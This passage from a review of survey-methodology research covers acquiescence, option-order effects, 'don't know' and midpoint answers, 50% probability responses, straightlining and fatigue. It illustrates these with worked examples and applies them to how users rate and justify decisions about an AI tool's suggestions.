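The item-specific format did not help with a third question, about whether doctors keep the whole truth from their patients. The item-specific version had a quality of only 0.21, compared with 0.48 for the "usually" version. Saris and colleagues think that patients don't know what their doctors leave out, and better response options can't make up for that.

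The agree/disagree questions came later in the interview, so tiredness might have made those answers worse. Two further experiments make this unlikely to be the whole explanation. In one, people first rated statements about their jobs from "not at all true" to "very true" and later answered item-specific questions. The item-specific questions still had higher quality (about 0.8 compared with 0.6). Belgium was the only country where the statements did better. In the other experiment, on attitudes to immigration, one group answered the same item-specific questions a second time at the point when other groups answered agree/disagree versions, and the item-specific questions still did better.

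These results don't prove that acquiescence made the agree/disagree questions worse. A habit of agreeing should lower validity, because it is a reaction to the format. Validity was low for the agree/disagree questions about doctors, although Saris and colleagues note that other reactions to the format could have the same effect. In the experiment about jobs, however, validity was close to 1 in both formats. The agree/disagree questions did worse there because people's answers contained more random error, which extra mental work could cause even if nobody was agreeing by default.

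Earlier comparisons of the two formats gave mixed results. Lelkes and Weiss (2015) point out in *Much ado about acquiescence* that the American National Election Study has nevertheless adopted item-specific wording for some questions. The election study has also tried asking people which of two opposite statements is more likely to be true, and then how confident they are. Hill and Roberts think this probably reduces acquiescence, though people may still lean toward agreement when they rate their confidence.

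Before asking for a decision, an AI tool could ask, "Do you agree that this dataset suits your hypothesis?", which encourages the student to say yes. It could instead ask, "How well does this dataset suit your hypothesis?" This gives the student no statement to agree with, but a student who wants to finish quickly can still choose "quite well" without opening the dataset.

### Why the order of options matters

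Satisficing theory predicts that people reading a list of options will choose an option more often when it comes early (a primacy effect), because tired readers stop at the first acceptable one.

When an interviewer reads the list aloud, the theory predicts a recency effect, in which people choose an option more often because it comes late. A listener has little time to think about the first option before hearing the second. The interviewer pauses only after the last option, which is then the easiest to remember and think about. Krosnick and Alwin proposed this explanation in 1987, when researchers had documented many order effects but had no general theory of them.

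A rival explanation, the cognitive elaboration model, also relies on the fact that people think most about the early options in a written list and the late ones in a spoken list. But extra thought can count against an option as well as for it. Suppose a questionnaire asks which of five unpopular taxes the government should raise. Readers will think of the most objections to the first tax, so they may choose one further down. If implausible options got less support when they came first in a written list, this would be evidence for the elaboration model over the idea that people simply stop at the first acceptable option.

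### 548 experiments by telephone

The polling company Gallup routinely reverses the order of options for half of its respondents, which has produced an unusually large collection of experiments. *Response Order Effects in Dichotomous Categorical Questions Presented Orally* (Holbrook, Krosnick and colleagues, 2007) analyzed 548 of these experiments from telephone surveys between 1995 and 2000. Each question had two options, such as whether Bill Clinton was "trustworthy or dangerous".

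| Result | Share of experiments |
|---|---|
| Significant recency effect | 19.2% |
| Recency effect, not significant | 42.7% |
| No difference | 1.1% |
| Primacy effect, not significant | 35.2% |
| Significant primacy effect | 1.8% |

Significant recency effects were more than ten times as common as significant primacy effects, as the theory predicts for spoken questions. Chance alone would produce about as many of one as of the other.

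On average, an option gained only 2.19 percentage points when it came last instead of first. A single poll would usually miss an effect this small, because with 853 respondents, the average for these experiments, a difference has to be roughly 6 or 7 points to be statistically significant. If an AI company shuffles the options in a menu for a few hundred users and finds no effect, order could still make a difference.

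The shift also varied greatly by education. It was 2.9 points among people who had not finished high school, 2.6 among those who had finished it but not gone to college, and 0.6 among people with at least some college education.

Harder questions also produced larger shifts. Holbrook and colleagues scored difficulty from 0 to 1, based on the number of sentences in a question and the length of its sentences and words. Each 0.1 increase in difficulty was associated with an extra 2.8 points of recency in the least educated group and 2.1 in the middle group, but only 0.1 among people with some college education. Satisficing theory predicts this pattern, in which difficulty has the largest effect on people with the least ability, and Holbrook and colleagues describe their study as the first to support it.

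However, the comparisons by education and question difficulty are weaker evidence than the experiments themselves, because Gallup randomly assigned the order of the options but not these two factors. Long questions may be about unfamiliar issues, and people with less schooling may know less about politics. Either could produce larger order effects even if everyone tried equally hard.

Poor memory is another possible cause. Working memory usually declines in old age, so if people chose the last option mainly because they had forgotten the first, older people should show larger effects. But the average shift was about the same in both groups, at 2.1 points among people aged 65 and over and 2.2 among younger people. Difficult questions affected the older group more, so memory may still contribute when a question is long.

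Sentence structure also affected the answers. Some questions, such as "How do you feel about President Bill Clinton? Is he trustworthy or dangerous?", seem complete before the interviewer has read any options, so listeners may start forming an answer after the first sentence. Recency effects were 1.5 points smaller for these questions than for those whose wording shows that options will follow, such as "Which of the following...?"

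Holbrook and colleagues suggest that researchers might use the seemingly open format more often, but they warn that it could remove order effects without reducing careless answers. Some careless respondents may settle on the first option that matches their early thought while others choose the last one they hear, and the two groups could cancel each other out. Similarly, shuffling a menu of reasons in an AI tool could reveal no order effect even if many users choose without thinking.

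These effects may differ in size in AI tools, because most show their options on a screen. Recency would matter only in a voice assistant that reads the options aloud.

### Watching people read

People may choose early options in a list because they never look at the later ones, but researchers long had to infer this from the answers. Galesic, Tourangeau and colleagues (2008), in *Eye-Tracking Data*, tested the explanation by recording eye movements during a web survey. Respondents spent more time looking at the first few options than at those near the end, which helps explain why they tended to choose early options regardless of content. Some respondents took such shortcuts more than others.

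This is more direct evidence for satisficing than a difference between two wordings, because it shows how people treated the options before answering. But a short look, like a quick answer, doesn't always mean carelessness.

Rating scales make this problem worse. A person who sees "agree strongly" at one end can guess what is at the other. In *Investigating response order effects in web surveys using eye tracking*, Höhne and Lenzner (2015) showed 84 people questions with six-point scales. One group saw scales that ran from "agree strongly" to "disagree strongly", and the other saw them reversed. Respondents didn't read all the categories or give them equal attention, which Höhne and Lenzner take as support for satisficing theory. But someone who understands the scale can skip several categories and still answer accurately.

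Reversing the scale had only small effects on the answers, and these were more likely when the options ran down the page than when they ran across it. *Effects of Response Option Order on Likert-Type Psychometric Properties and Reactions* summarizes ten rating-scale studies from the past half century. In all but one, reversing the scale changed the average answer by less than a fifth of a standard deviation. Order effects are probably a smaller problem for an AI tool that asks for confidence on a scale from 1 to 5 than for one that offers a list of unrelated reasons.

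Galesic and colleagues also found that people were reluctant to read definitions that were only a mouse click away, and paid little attention to options that were hidden at first. Many AI tools put the source or explanation for a suggestion behind a click. If their users behave like these respondents, many will give a reason for accepting a suggestion without opening the evidence for it.

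## Experiments that offer "don't know" and middle answers

A user who hasn't opened the evidence for an AI suggestion may have no idea whether the suggestion is any good, so the tool's designer has to decide whether to offer "not sure" as an answer. Survey researchers have argued for decades about the same choice. Offering "don't know" may keep people who have no opinion from making one up. But it may also attract people who have an opinion, or could form one in a few seconds, and who choose "don't know" because it is less work.

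### Nine experiments with "no opinion"

*The Impact of "No Opinion" Response Options on Data Quality* (Krosnick, Holbrook and colleagues, 2002) used nine experiments in three household surveys to test whether a "no opinion" option draws people who have no opinion or encourages people who have one to avoid the effort of reporting it. The least educated respondents chose this option most often. It was also more popular when people answered in secret instead of aloud, when the question came late in the survey, and among people who put little effort into answering.

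Satisficing theory predicts all of these results, but some have other explanations. As with order effects, less educated people may know less about the subjects, and people may admit ignorance more readily when no interviewer can hear them. The effect of asking a question late in the interview is harder to explain in these ways, since people don't lose their opinions as an interview goes on.

Krosnick, Holbrook and colleagues also tested whether omitting the "no opinion" option made answers worse, partly by checking whether answers stayed consistent over time. Suppose 100 people answer a yes/no question twice, a month apart. Eighty have firm opinions and repeat their answers, while 20 have no opinion and answer at random. About 10 of those 20 will match their first answer by chance, so about 90 of the 100 will look consistent. A "no opinion" option that removed exactly those 20 would raise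 consistency to 100%.

Someone who says yes to everything would also pass this test, so it helps to test whether answers change when the question does. If a survey asks some people whether they would pay $10 toward a new park and others whether they would pay $100, people who are thinking about the question will say yes less often at the higher price, while habitual yes-sayers will say yes just as often.

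Leaving out the "no opinion" option did not make the answers worse on either test. Many of the people who would have chosen it seem to have had something meaningful to report, though a small group of guessers could go unnoticed in whole-sample results.

### A correlation that disappeared

Other evidence suggests that a survey without a "no opinion" option can be badly misleading. Krosnick and Alwin describe an example from Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser's 1981 work. The survey asked whether Russian leaders really wanted to get along with the United States, and whether Arab nations were working for a real peace with Israel. When it didn't offer "no opinion", people who believed in one side's good intentions usually believed in the other's. When it asked people whether they had an opinion, and the researchers excluded those who said no, the correlation fell to zero.

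This could happen in a hypothetical survey of 400 people, 200 of whom have real opinions on both questions. Their two opinions are unrelated, so 50 people give each of the four possible pairs of yes-or-no answers. The other 200 know nothing about either subject and answer from a general feeling about foreign governments, so 100 say yes to both and 100 say no to both.

| Respondents | Yes to both | Yes, then no | No, then yes | No to both | Correlation |
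|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 400 | 150 | 50 | 50 | 150 | 0.5 |
| The 200 with opinions | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 0 |

If this is what happened, the filter removed a false result. But the figures would be the same if the second 200 people sincerely believed that foreign governments are all equally trustworthy, or equally untrustworthy, and said "no opinion" only because it was quicker. In that case the filter removed a real connection. Krosnick and Alwin acknowledged that it is hard to tell which result is correct, since people could be satisficing either by saying "don't know" when the survey offers it or by giving an opinion when it doesn't.

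People who write knowledge tests have a similar problem, although they know the right answers. *Re-Evaluating the Appropriateness of the "Don't Know" Response Option*, which is about tests of autism knowledge, explains that test writers offer "don't know" to discourage guessing, because lucky guesses inflate scores. But the option also hides partial knowledge, since someone who can confidently rule out two answers may still choose "don't know". Similarly, a student reviewing a dataset suggested by an AI tool could be unable to judge its quality but still see that it covers the wrong years. That is enough to reject the suggestion, but a "not sure" button might stop the student from using what they know.

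### What people mean by "neither"

The midpoint of a rating scale is a less obvious way to avoid the work of answering. A person who chooses "neither agree nor disagree" may be neutral, may lean one way without wanting to work out which, or may have no opinion. Split-ballot experiments show that more people take a middle position when a question offers one, which we would expect in all three cases.

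Researchers can learn more by asking a follow-up question. Malhotra, Krosnick and Thomas (2009) asked people who had chosen the midpoint whether they leaned toward one side. Counting these leanings as opinions did not make the answers more valid, so the researchers concluded that people at the midpoint "belonged there". But the follow-up question couldn't reveal whether someone had chosen the midpoint because they had no opinion.

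Sturgis, Roberts and Smith (2014), in *Middle alternatives revisited*, asked people what they meant by a middle answer. In 2008, interviewers in Britain asked each of 3,113 people one of three questions, about satisfaction with the European Commission, the importance of Britain being at the forefront of nanotechnology, or whether the advantages of genetically modified food outweigh its dangers. Anyone who answered "neither" then had to say whether they didn't really have an opinion, had one that was "right in the middle", or meant something else. Those who meant something else explained in their own words, and coders sorted their explanations.

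| Question | Had no opinion | Neutral | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Commission | 79% | 18% | 3% |
| Nanotechnology | 84% | 13% | 3% |
| Genetically modified food | 69% | 26% | 5% |

Counting these hidden "don't knows" greatly changes the estimates of public opinion. Based on the first answers alone, 30% of people were neutral about the European Commission and 29% had no opinion. After the follow-up, about 5% were neutral and 52% had no opinion.

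Among people with no opinion of the Commission, 46% of those who had said "neither" were fairly or very interested in politics, compared with 30% of those who had openly said "don't know". This doesn't fit satisficing theory, which predicts that people with little interest in a subject will be the most eager to avoid the effort of answering. The pattern was similar for genetically modified food, but weaker and not statistically significant for nanotechnology. Sturgis and colleagues attribute the pattern to embarrassment, since people who follow public affairs feel that they ought to have an opinion. Sturgis and Smith had earlier found that people who say they are interested in politics are also the most likely to give opinions on issues that don't exist.

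The follow-up question was a poor way to identify satisficers. Its list had no answer for people who leaned one way but hadn't wanted to think about it, and few people would volunteer that. "I don't really have an opinion" was first on the list and easy to say. Three people said they were neither satisfied nor dissatisfied with the Commission because it did not have Britain's interests at heart. The coders counted them as neutral, but they sound dissatisfied.

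Sturgis and colleagues also chose subjects that few people had thought about, to find enough people without opinions. Hidden "don't knows" are probably less common on familiar subjects.

In the first survey, interviewers accepted "don't know" but didn't show it on the card of options, so people without an opinion might have chosen "neither" as the closest option. Sturgis and colleagues therefore ran a second survey in which a random half of respondents saw "don't know" on the card. On the European Commission, about the same share chose "neither" with "don't know" on the card (24%) as without it (25%). "Don't know" answers rose from 24% to 31%, but the increase came from people who would otherwise have said they were satisfied or dissatisfied. They may have had opinions and chosen "don't know" to save effort, or they may be people who answer at random when it isn't shown. On genetically modified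 food, showing the option made almost no difference.

The confidence scale in Elkhodr and Gide's decision log has a midpoint too. A student who enters 3 out of 5 may be moderately sure or may have no idea, and the British results suggest that adding "don't know" to the scale wouldn't reliably separate the two. Sturgis and colleagues recommend a follow-up question, although this takes more time, or a clearer midpoint label. Embarrassment about not knowing could be a particular problem in the log, since a lecturer will mark it.

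### Fifty-fifty answers and rounding

When a question asks for a probability, 50% is the middle answer. It means that the event should happen half the time, but people also say "fifty-fifty" when they have no idea. Fischhoff and Bruine de Bruin (1999), in *Fifty-fifty=50%?*, discuss surveys in which implausibly many respondents answered 50% when asked for the chance of fairly unlikely events, such as dying from breast cancer. The excess disappeared when respondents had a scale with explicit options instead of supplying a number.

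The US Health and Retirement Study, a long-running survey of older Americans, asks people for the percent chance that they will live to a certain age. Hudomiet and Willis (2012), in *Estimating Second Order Probability Beliefs from Subjective Survival Data*, report that people over 84 gave 50% as their answer 16% of the time, although the question was about living to 100. In later rounds, interviewers asked people who said 50 whether they thought both outcomes were equally likely or they were "just unsure". About two-thirds said they were unsure.

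Bruine de Bruin and Carman (2012), in *Measuring risk perceptions*, asked 1,020 people to estimate their chances of living or dying in the next ten years, then asked whether that was a good estimate or they didn't know. People were more likely to say they didn't know after answering 50% than after giving other numbers, which helped explain why people with less education or weaker number skills gave the 50% answer more often. Estimates from people who said they didn't know were also less closely related to their age and illnesses, so they were less useful as measures of risk.

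Rounding can also produce 50s, as when someone who thinks the chance is 46% rounds to the nearest ten. Kleinjans and van Soest (2010), in *Nonresponse and Focal Point Answers to Subjective Probability Questions*, analyzed four questions from the Health and Retirement Study and found that rounding could account for almost all the 50s on three of them. Hudomiet and Willis mention another survey that asked people what range of probabilities they had in mind. About half said their number was exact, and the rest gave ranges that averaged 18 percentage points wide. If 50 usually meant "no idea", people who said 50 should have given much wider ranges than others, but there was no strong pattern of this kind.

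These findings conflict less than they seem to, because a person who is unsure may also round more coarsely. But they make it risky to assume that every answer of 50 is a way to avoid the question.

People round most of their percentages. In the experiment in *Surprisingly Rational* (2012), about 55% of answers on a 100-point scale were multiples of 5, although only about a fifth of the numbers on that scale are. In *Tail and Center Rounding of Probabilistic Expectations*, Giustinelli, Manski and Molinari (2018) studied answers to the Health and Retirement Study from 2002 to 2014. They found that about half of the respondents gave finer answers near 0 and 100 than in the middle of the scale, and only about 5% did the opposite. Finer answers near the ends make some sense, because a 3% risk is three times as large as a 1% risk, while the difference between 51% and 53% rarely matters.

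People with more education and better cognitive skills rounded less, which fits satisficing theory. But people may also round because a simple number is easier to communicate, or because a figure like 63% would suggest more knowledge than they have.

Hudomiet and Willis propose that answers of 0, 50 and 100 can all come from thin evidence. In their model, people have a range of possible probabilities in mind and report the one that seems most likely. Suppose a user has checked two of an AI tool's suggestions and both were good. The probability that best fits this experience is 100%, so the user reports 100%. But two successes are weak evidence, and a statistician who began with no view either way would average over all the possible probabilities and get (2 + 1) ÷ (2 + 2), or 75%. A user who has checked nothing has no single most likely value, and answers 50%. If the model is right, a user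 who gives a confidence rating of 100% may know very little.

*Fooling Yourself* (2026) also suggests that people don't choose 50% only to save effort. In its experiment, some participants moved their stated belief to exactly 50% after receiving an uninformative clue, even when their previous answer had been far from 50%. The slider didn't default to 50%, and repeating the previous answer would have been at least as easy.

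### What a pile of 50s does to a measure of calibration

Suppose a company asks its staff to review 1,000 AI suggestions and enter the percent chance that each of their decisions is right, and that 80% of the suggestions are good. On 300 of them, the staff have no idea, so they accept the suggestion and enter 50%. They are right on 240 of these because the AI was right. On the other 700, they enter their real estimates, which are perfectly calibrated.

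| Confidence entered | Decisions | Right | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 300 | 270 | 90% |
| 70% | 300 | 210 | 70% |
| 50%, meant as a number | 100 | 50 | 50% |
| 50%, meant as "no idea" | 300 | 240 | 80% |

The supervisor can't tell the two kinds of 50 apart and sees 400 decisions at 50% confidence, of which 290 (72.5%) were right. The staff seem to be right slightly more often when they say 50% than when they say 70%. Their average confidence is 68%, but they were right 77% of the time. The supervisor concludes that they are underconfident and should trust their judgment more, even though they hadn't used it on the 300 decisions that caused the gap.

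With a worse AI tool, the same staff would wrongly appear overconfident instead, even though their ability to judge their own knowledge had not changed. If only 30% of the suggestions they accepted with "no idea" were good, they would be right on 90 of those 300 decisions, and the share of correct decisions at 50% confidence would fall to 35%.

*What Number is “Fifty‐Fifty”?* (Bruine de Bruin, Fischbeck and colleagues, 2002) warns that such answers are a problem for anyone who relies on probability judgments, and discusses redistributing the excess 50s. This might correct the overall figures, but the supervisor still wouldn't know which 50s were real estimates.

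The company could instead put a "no idea" button next to the scale. The experiments by Krosnick, Holbrook and colleagues suggest that some staff would press it when they could have given a number, especially late in the day. Seeing the AI's advice may also change how willing people are to admit that they don't know. Unnecessary presses do less harm if the button sends the AI's suggestion to a colleague to check, because a bad suggestion then won't go straight through, even if the person pressed the button out of laziness.

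## Identical ratings in real survey data

Unlike wording and order effects, identical ratings (straightlining) are visible in a single person's answers, so researchers can look for them in any survey that includes a list of ratings. But researchers then have no comparison group to show how the same people would have answered with more effort.

### Thirteen qualities of a child

The best-known early study uses the 1980 General Social Survey, which interviewed a national sample of American adults in person. Interviewers showed a random third of them a card listing 13 qualities that a child might have, including honesty, good manners, obedience and an interest in how and why things happen, and asked them to rate the importance of each on a five-point scale. Krosnick and Alwin expected the list to encourage satisficing because all the qualities are desirable, so someone who didn't want to weigh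 them against each other could call them all extremely important.

Of the 468 people who rated the list, 9.8% gave all 13 qualities the same rating, and 42% gave the same rating to at least nine.

People with more education varied their ratings more. The variance of a person's 13 ratings, a measure of their spread, averaged 0.32 among people who had not finished high school and 0.63 among college graduates. Satisficing theory predicts this if education is a fair measure of ability. But the correlation between education and variance was 0.25, so education explained only about 6% of the differences in variance. Krosnick and Alwin also acknowledged that some people may really value the qualities more equally than others do.

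Straightlining can make unrelated opinions look related, as a general feeling about foreign governments could in the survey about Russian and Arab leaders. Someone who rates everything 5 rates both obedience and curiosity higher than someone who rates everything 3.

Krosnick and Alwin suspected that this had happened with the child qualities. In earlier studies, parents had ranked such qualities instead of rating them, and those who ranked conformity high tended to rank self-direction low. In the 1980 ratings, the correlation between these two values was only −0.12. Krosnick and Alwin recalculated it after removing the people who varied their ratings least, then repeated this with increasingly strict cutoffs.

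| People removed | Share of the sample removed | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0% | −0.12 |
| Rated all 13 qualities alike | 10% | −0.12 |
| Rated at least 12 alike | 15% | −0.23 |
| Rated at least 11 alike | 21% | −0.27 |
| Rated at least 10 alike | 30% | −0.35 |
| Rated at least 9 alike | 42% | −0.43 |
| Rated at least 8 alike | over 42% | −0.47 |

Removing the perfect straightliners made almost no difference, perhaps because the statistical model already allowed for a general tendency to rate everything high or low. The correlation became much stronger only when Krosnick and Alwin removed some people whose ratings weren't all identical, and it's harder to believe that all of these people were careless. Some could easily have sincerely thought that both obedience and curiosity are very important. Without such people, the remaining sample will tend to show a sharper trade-off between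 the two values. Rankings also force a trade-off, since moving one quality up moves another down, so the trimmed ratings would probably resemble the rankings to some extent even if everyone had answered carefully.

The results for education are somewhat more convincing. Ranking studies had found that more educated parents value self-direction more, but the link was weak in the full set of ratings, at about 0.15. It rose to 0.22 without the perfect straightliners and 0.35 in the most heavily trimmed sample. Less educated people were more likely to rate everything highly, including self-direction, which could have hidden a real difference.

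### Different measures of the same ratings

Counting people whose ratings are all identical is the simplest measure of straightlining, but it misses anyone who changes a single answer. According to *Straightlining prevalence across domains of social media use*, partial straightlining may be a better sign of carelessness in a long list, because perfect straightlining becomes less likely as the list grows. Researchers can measure partial straightlining by the variance of the ratings or by the longest run of identical answers.

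Suppose two hotel guests rate eight features of their stay from 1 to 5. The first guest's ratings are 5, 5, 5, 5, 5, 5, 1, 1, and the second's are 4, 3, 5, 4, 3, 5, 4, 4.

| Measure | First guest | Second guest |
|---|---|---|
| All ratings identical | No | No |
| Average rating | 4 | 4 |
| Variance | 3 | 0.5 |
| Longest run | 6 | 2 |
| Probability of differentiation | 0.375 | 0.625 |

The variance is the average squared distance from the guest's average rating. Six of the first guest's ratings are 1 point from the average and two are 3 points from it, so the variance is (6 × 1 + 2 × 9) ÷ 8 = 3. Four of the second guest's ratings are 1 point away and the rest are exactly average, so the variance is 4 ÷ 8 = 0.5. By this measure, the first guest made far greater distinctions. By the longest run, the first guest seems to have made fewer distinctions, having given the same rating six times in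 a row.

The probability of differentiation is the chance that two ratings picked at random from a person's answers will differ, if the same rating can be picked twice. Three-quarters of the first guest's ratings are 5 and a quarter are 1, so the probability is 1 − (0.75² + 0.25²) = 0.375. It is higher for someone who uses more points on the scale and uses them more evenly. Variance is highest when half the ratings are at the top of the scale and half are at the bottom, and Krosnick and Alwin point out that such ratings don't show subtle judgment.

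Krosnick and Alwin expected parents to take more care than other people, but the result depended on the measure. The two groups did not differ significantly in variance, but parents had a significantly lower probability of differentiation, at 0.43 compared with 0.48 for people without children. Krosnick and Alwin suggested that being a parent might be a poor measure of interest in the subject, or that interest might not matter. They also suggested that people who are deeply involved in a subject may use fewer categories when they rate it. If so, some of the most committed parents would look like satisficers.

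### Honest straight lines

Teenagers who have never been bullied should answer "never" to every question about bullying. Reuning and Plutzer (2020) use this example in *Valid vs. Invalid Straightlining* to show that people can read every question carefully, answer truthfully and still give the same answer to all of them.

Honest straightlining seems to be very common on some subjects. *Straightlining in Web survey panels over time* (Schonlau and Toepoel, 2015) examined ten sets of questions from the LISS panel, a large random sample of Dutch households whose members answer online surveys every month. On the four sets where identical answers were plausible, between 15% and 46% of people straightlined in the first year. For instance, someone who isn't religious could reasonably answer "no" to every question about belief in the Bible, the Koran and prayer. Fewer than 2% straightlined on any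 of the six sets where identical answers were implausible. One of these asked people to rate their confidence in 16 institutions, including the Dutch parliament and the United Nations, on an 11-point scale.

People with a university education straightlined less than those with only a secondary education on eight of the ten sets, but more on the two about religion. The theory doesn't predict this exception, but it makes sense if more graduates honestly answer "no" to every religious question.

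Reuning and Plutzer used a simulation to estimate how often careful people would straightline on five statements about satisfaction with life. In the 2006 wave of the Health and Retirement Study, 16.4% of respondents gave all five the same rating. The simulation created 1,000 careful respondents, each with a true level of satisfaction. Their private answer to each statement was 0.8 times that level plus a random error, and the model converted that answer into one of six options from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree".

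Suppose a respondent's true satisfaction is 2.5, on a scale where 0 is neutral and any private answer above 1 becomes "strongly agree". Their private answers average 0.8 × 2.5 = 2. If the errors have a standard deviation of 0.7, each answer has about a 92.3% chance of being above 1. The chance that all five are above 1 is 0.923⁵, or about 67%. If clearer questions reduced the standard deviation to 0.5, that chance would rise to 89%, so better questions produce more identical ratings from people with strong views.

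Overall, 7.3% of the simulated respondents straightlined. The figure rose to 11.4% when Reuning and Plutzer reduced the random error, and to 16.3%, almost exactly the rate in the real survey, when they also made the answers reflect satisfaction more closely. However, the error in the real answers was closer to that in the first version of the simulation, so some of the real straightliners were probably careless.

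A reversed item helps tell the two groups apart. Someone who strongly agrees that they are satisfied with their life should strongly disagree that they are unhappy with it. In the simulation, reversing one of the five statements cut straightlining among careful people from 7.3% to 0.1%. If many real respondents still straightline on such a list, most of them probably haven't read it properly, though a few may have misread the reversed item. The child qualities had no reversed item, so Krosnick and Alwin couldn't make this check.

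Reversed items don't help much with people who choose the midpoint, because someone with neutral views can honestly give a neutral answer to both a statement and its opposite. Questions about how often something happens are also hard to reverse without awkward wording, such as asking people how often they did not protest.

Researchers who can't separate honest straightliners from careless ones sometimes delete them all. Reuning and Plutzer tested the effect of this in a simulation that estimated how strongly experiences of discrimination were related to lower life satisfaction. When they deleted the straightliners, all of whom were careful by design, the estimate shrank by 13% in the first version of the simulation and 24% in the version with the best questions. Schonlau and Toepoel suggest running the analysis both with and without straightliners.

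If an AI tool asks users to rate the quality of each suggestion, its designers could include a bad suggestion as a kind of reversed item. A user who rates ten suggestions 4 out of 5 may think they are all good, but a 4 for an obviously bad one would be suspicious. This test wouldn't work for confidence ratings, because a user can be just as sure about rejecting a bad suggestion as about accepting a good one. The designers would instead need to mix easy decisions with hard ones.

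### How common straightlining is

Published rates of identical answers vary widely. In *Using the Theory of Satisficing to Evaluate the Quality of Survey Data*, Barge and Gehlbach (2012) counted students who gave the same answer to every question in at least one set of five or more. The rate was 4% in a survey at 15 Lithuanian colleges and universities and 19% at a highly selective American university.

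The American students weren't necessarily more careless on any given question. Their survey had more than 250 questions, compared with about 75 in Lithuania, so they probably had more opportunities to straightline. If students had an independent 2% chance of straightlining on each set of questions, about 4% would do so at least once in two sets and 18% at least once in ten. Straightlining was also more common late in both surveys. The American students received $15 for finishing, which may have encouraged some to click through to the end.

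The number of items in a list doesn't fully explain how often respondents give identical ratings. Schonlau and Toepoel mention a study by Couper and colleagues in which only 1.1% of respondents gave the same answer to all 13 items, compared with 9.8% for the 13 child qualities. The child qualities are all desirable, so the higher rate could mean either that more respondents honestly rated them the same or that more were tempted to take a shortcut.

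Even a small number of straightliners can make a questionnaire look more reliable than it is. Researchers often check how similarly people answer related questions by measuring internal consistency, which normally runs from 0 to 1. Barge and Gehlbach gave each student a satisficing score based on straightlining, skipping questions, rushing and quitting early. On 17 questions about the skills that Lithuanian students had developed, internal consistency was 0.90 among students who did none of these things and 0.97 among those with the highest scores. Removing the straightliners from the high-scoring group lowered its internal consistency to 0.92.

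### Whether the same people do it every time

If straightlining comes from a lasting lack of ability, the same kinds of people should do it in survey after survey. *Is undesirable answer behaviour consistent across surveys?* (Bais, Schouten and Toepoel, 2022) tested this with ten LISS panel surveys on a wide range of subjects. It compared age and education groups on eight behaviors, including straightlining, acquiescence and "don't know" answers. No group consistently showed more of any behavior than the others, and a group that showed more of it in one survey often showed less in another. Bais and colleagues concluded that the survey and its questions may matter more than people's cognitive ability.

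Age and education are crude measures of ability, and individuals could be consistent even if these groups are not. *Investigating Response Patterns across Surveys* (Bais, Schouten and Toepoel, 2020) found signs that individuals were consistent mainly in how fast they answered and how often they refused to tell. *Identifying Optimizers, Extremists, and Indifferents* (Witton and Cornesse, 2025) found more stability. The same three patterns of satisficing appeared in three waves of a panel survey, and a person's pattern in one wave helped predict their satisficing in the next.

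Repeated straightlining still doesn't prove that someone is careless. In a panel that asks the same questions each year, an atheist will honestly answer "no" to every religious question each time. A rise in straightlining is more suspicious when identical answers are implausible. On one set of political questions in the LISS panel, straightlining rose from 1.1% in the first year to 4.0% in the seventh. Schonlau and Toepoel suggest that people answered burdensome questions less carefully as the novelty of the panel wore off.

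A randomized experiment casts some doubt on the idea that repetition makes people careless in general. In *Satisficing Response Behavior Across Time*, Kraemer, Silber and colleagues (2023) asked one group of Germans the same questions in six waves and another group only in the last. Satisficing did not change over the six waves. But the experiment did not measure straightlining, as it did acquiescence, "don't know" answers and the choice of early options, and it lasted little more than a year.

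### Grids and separate questions

Online surveys often arrange ratings in a grid, with the items in rows and the answers in columns. A respondent can easily satisfice by clicking straight down one column. According to Reuning and Plutzer, earlier research found more straightlining in grids than in separate questions, though some people straightline even when they see one question at a time.

*Comparing Grids With Vertical and Horizontal Item-by-Item Formats for PCs and Smartphones* describes the existing evidence for the advantage of separate questions over grids as mixed. Its experiment, with 1,476 people in Spain, compared the two formats on computers and phones. The most striking difference was that phone users who saw separate questions skipped many more of them when the "next" button was always visible.

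An AI tool that lists ten suggestions with a rating scale beside each one is using a grid. Showing the suggestions one at a time might make users less likely to repeat a rating, but more varied ratings wouldn't prove that users had thought harder, because clicking at random also produces varied ratings.

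## Experiments on length, question position and avoided follow-ups

Students in both surveys that Barge and Gehlbach studied straightlined more in the later parts, as we would expect if they were getting tired. But questionnaires often open with easy, interesting questions and leave dull or sensitive ones until the end, so late answers may be worse because of the questions' content.

To separate position from content, researchers ask the same question early for some randomly chosen people and late for others. Suppose a company asks its customers to write about their holidays and their insurance, and reverses the order for a random half. These are the average lengths of their answers:

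| Topic | Asked first | Asked second |
|---|---|---|
| Holidays | 20 words | 17 words |
| Insurance | 12 words | 10 words |

Answers are only two or three words shorter when their question comes second. The rest of the difference between the holiday and insurance answers arises because people have less to say about insurance. If the company had always asked about holidays first, it would have seen answers shrink from 20 words to 10 and might have blamed tiredness for the whole drop.

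Changing the order of questions also changes what people have just been thinking about, so it doesn't perfectly isolate the effect of tiredness. Someone who has just described a canceled flight may have more to say about insurance. Tiredness is a better explanation when asking questions later makes answers on many unrelated subjects worse in the same way.

### Faster, shorter and more alike

Galesic and Bosnjak (2009), in *Effects of Questionnaire Length on Participation and Indicators of Response Quality*, told people that a web survey would take 10, 20 or 30 minutes and varied the position of its questions. The longer the announced time, the fewer people started and finished the survey. People also answered questions near the end faster, gave shorter answers to open questions, and varied their ratings less within grids. Revilla and Hoehne (2020) note that people skipped more of the late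 questions too.

Practice could explain the faster answers, since people get used to a survey's layout, but it doesn't explain the shorter written answers and flatter ratings well. People who quit partway through are also probably less motivated than those who stay, so a more motivated group answered the late questions. If anything, this would make the decline look smaller than it was.

The shorter written answers matter most for AI tools, because they support the prediction that users' reasons will get thinner as the prompts accumulate.

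### The cost of an extra hour

Household surveys in poor countries can last for hours, which makes them useful for measuring fatigue. In *Exhaustive or Exhausting?*, Jeong, Aggarwal and colleagues (2022) studied interviews with more than 5,500 people in rural Liberia and Malawi that took about two and a half hours on average. Interviewers always began with the household and its farming. The researchers divided most of the other topics into three blocks and randomly assigned people to one of the six possible orders. On average, people reached the spending questions after about 91 minutes in one order and about 116 in another.

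Jeong and colleagues used only the delays that came from the random order. Comparing slow interviews with fast ones would have been misleading. A family that grows many crops answers more farming questions and so reaches the food questions later, but it may also buy less food because it grows its own.

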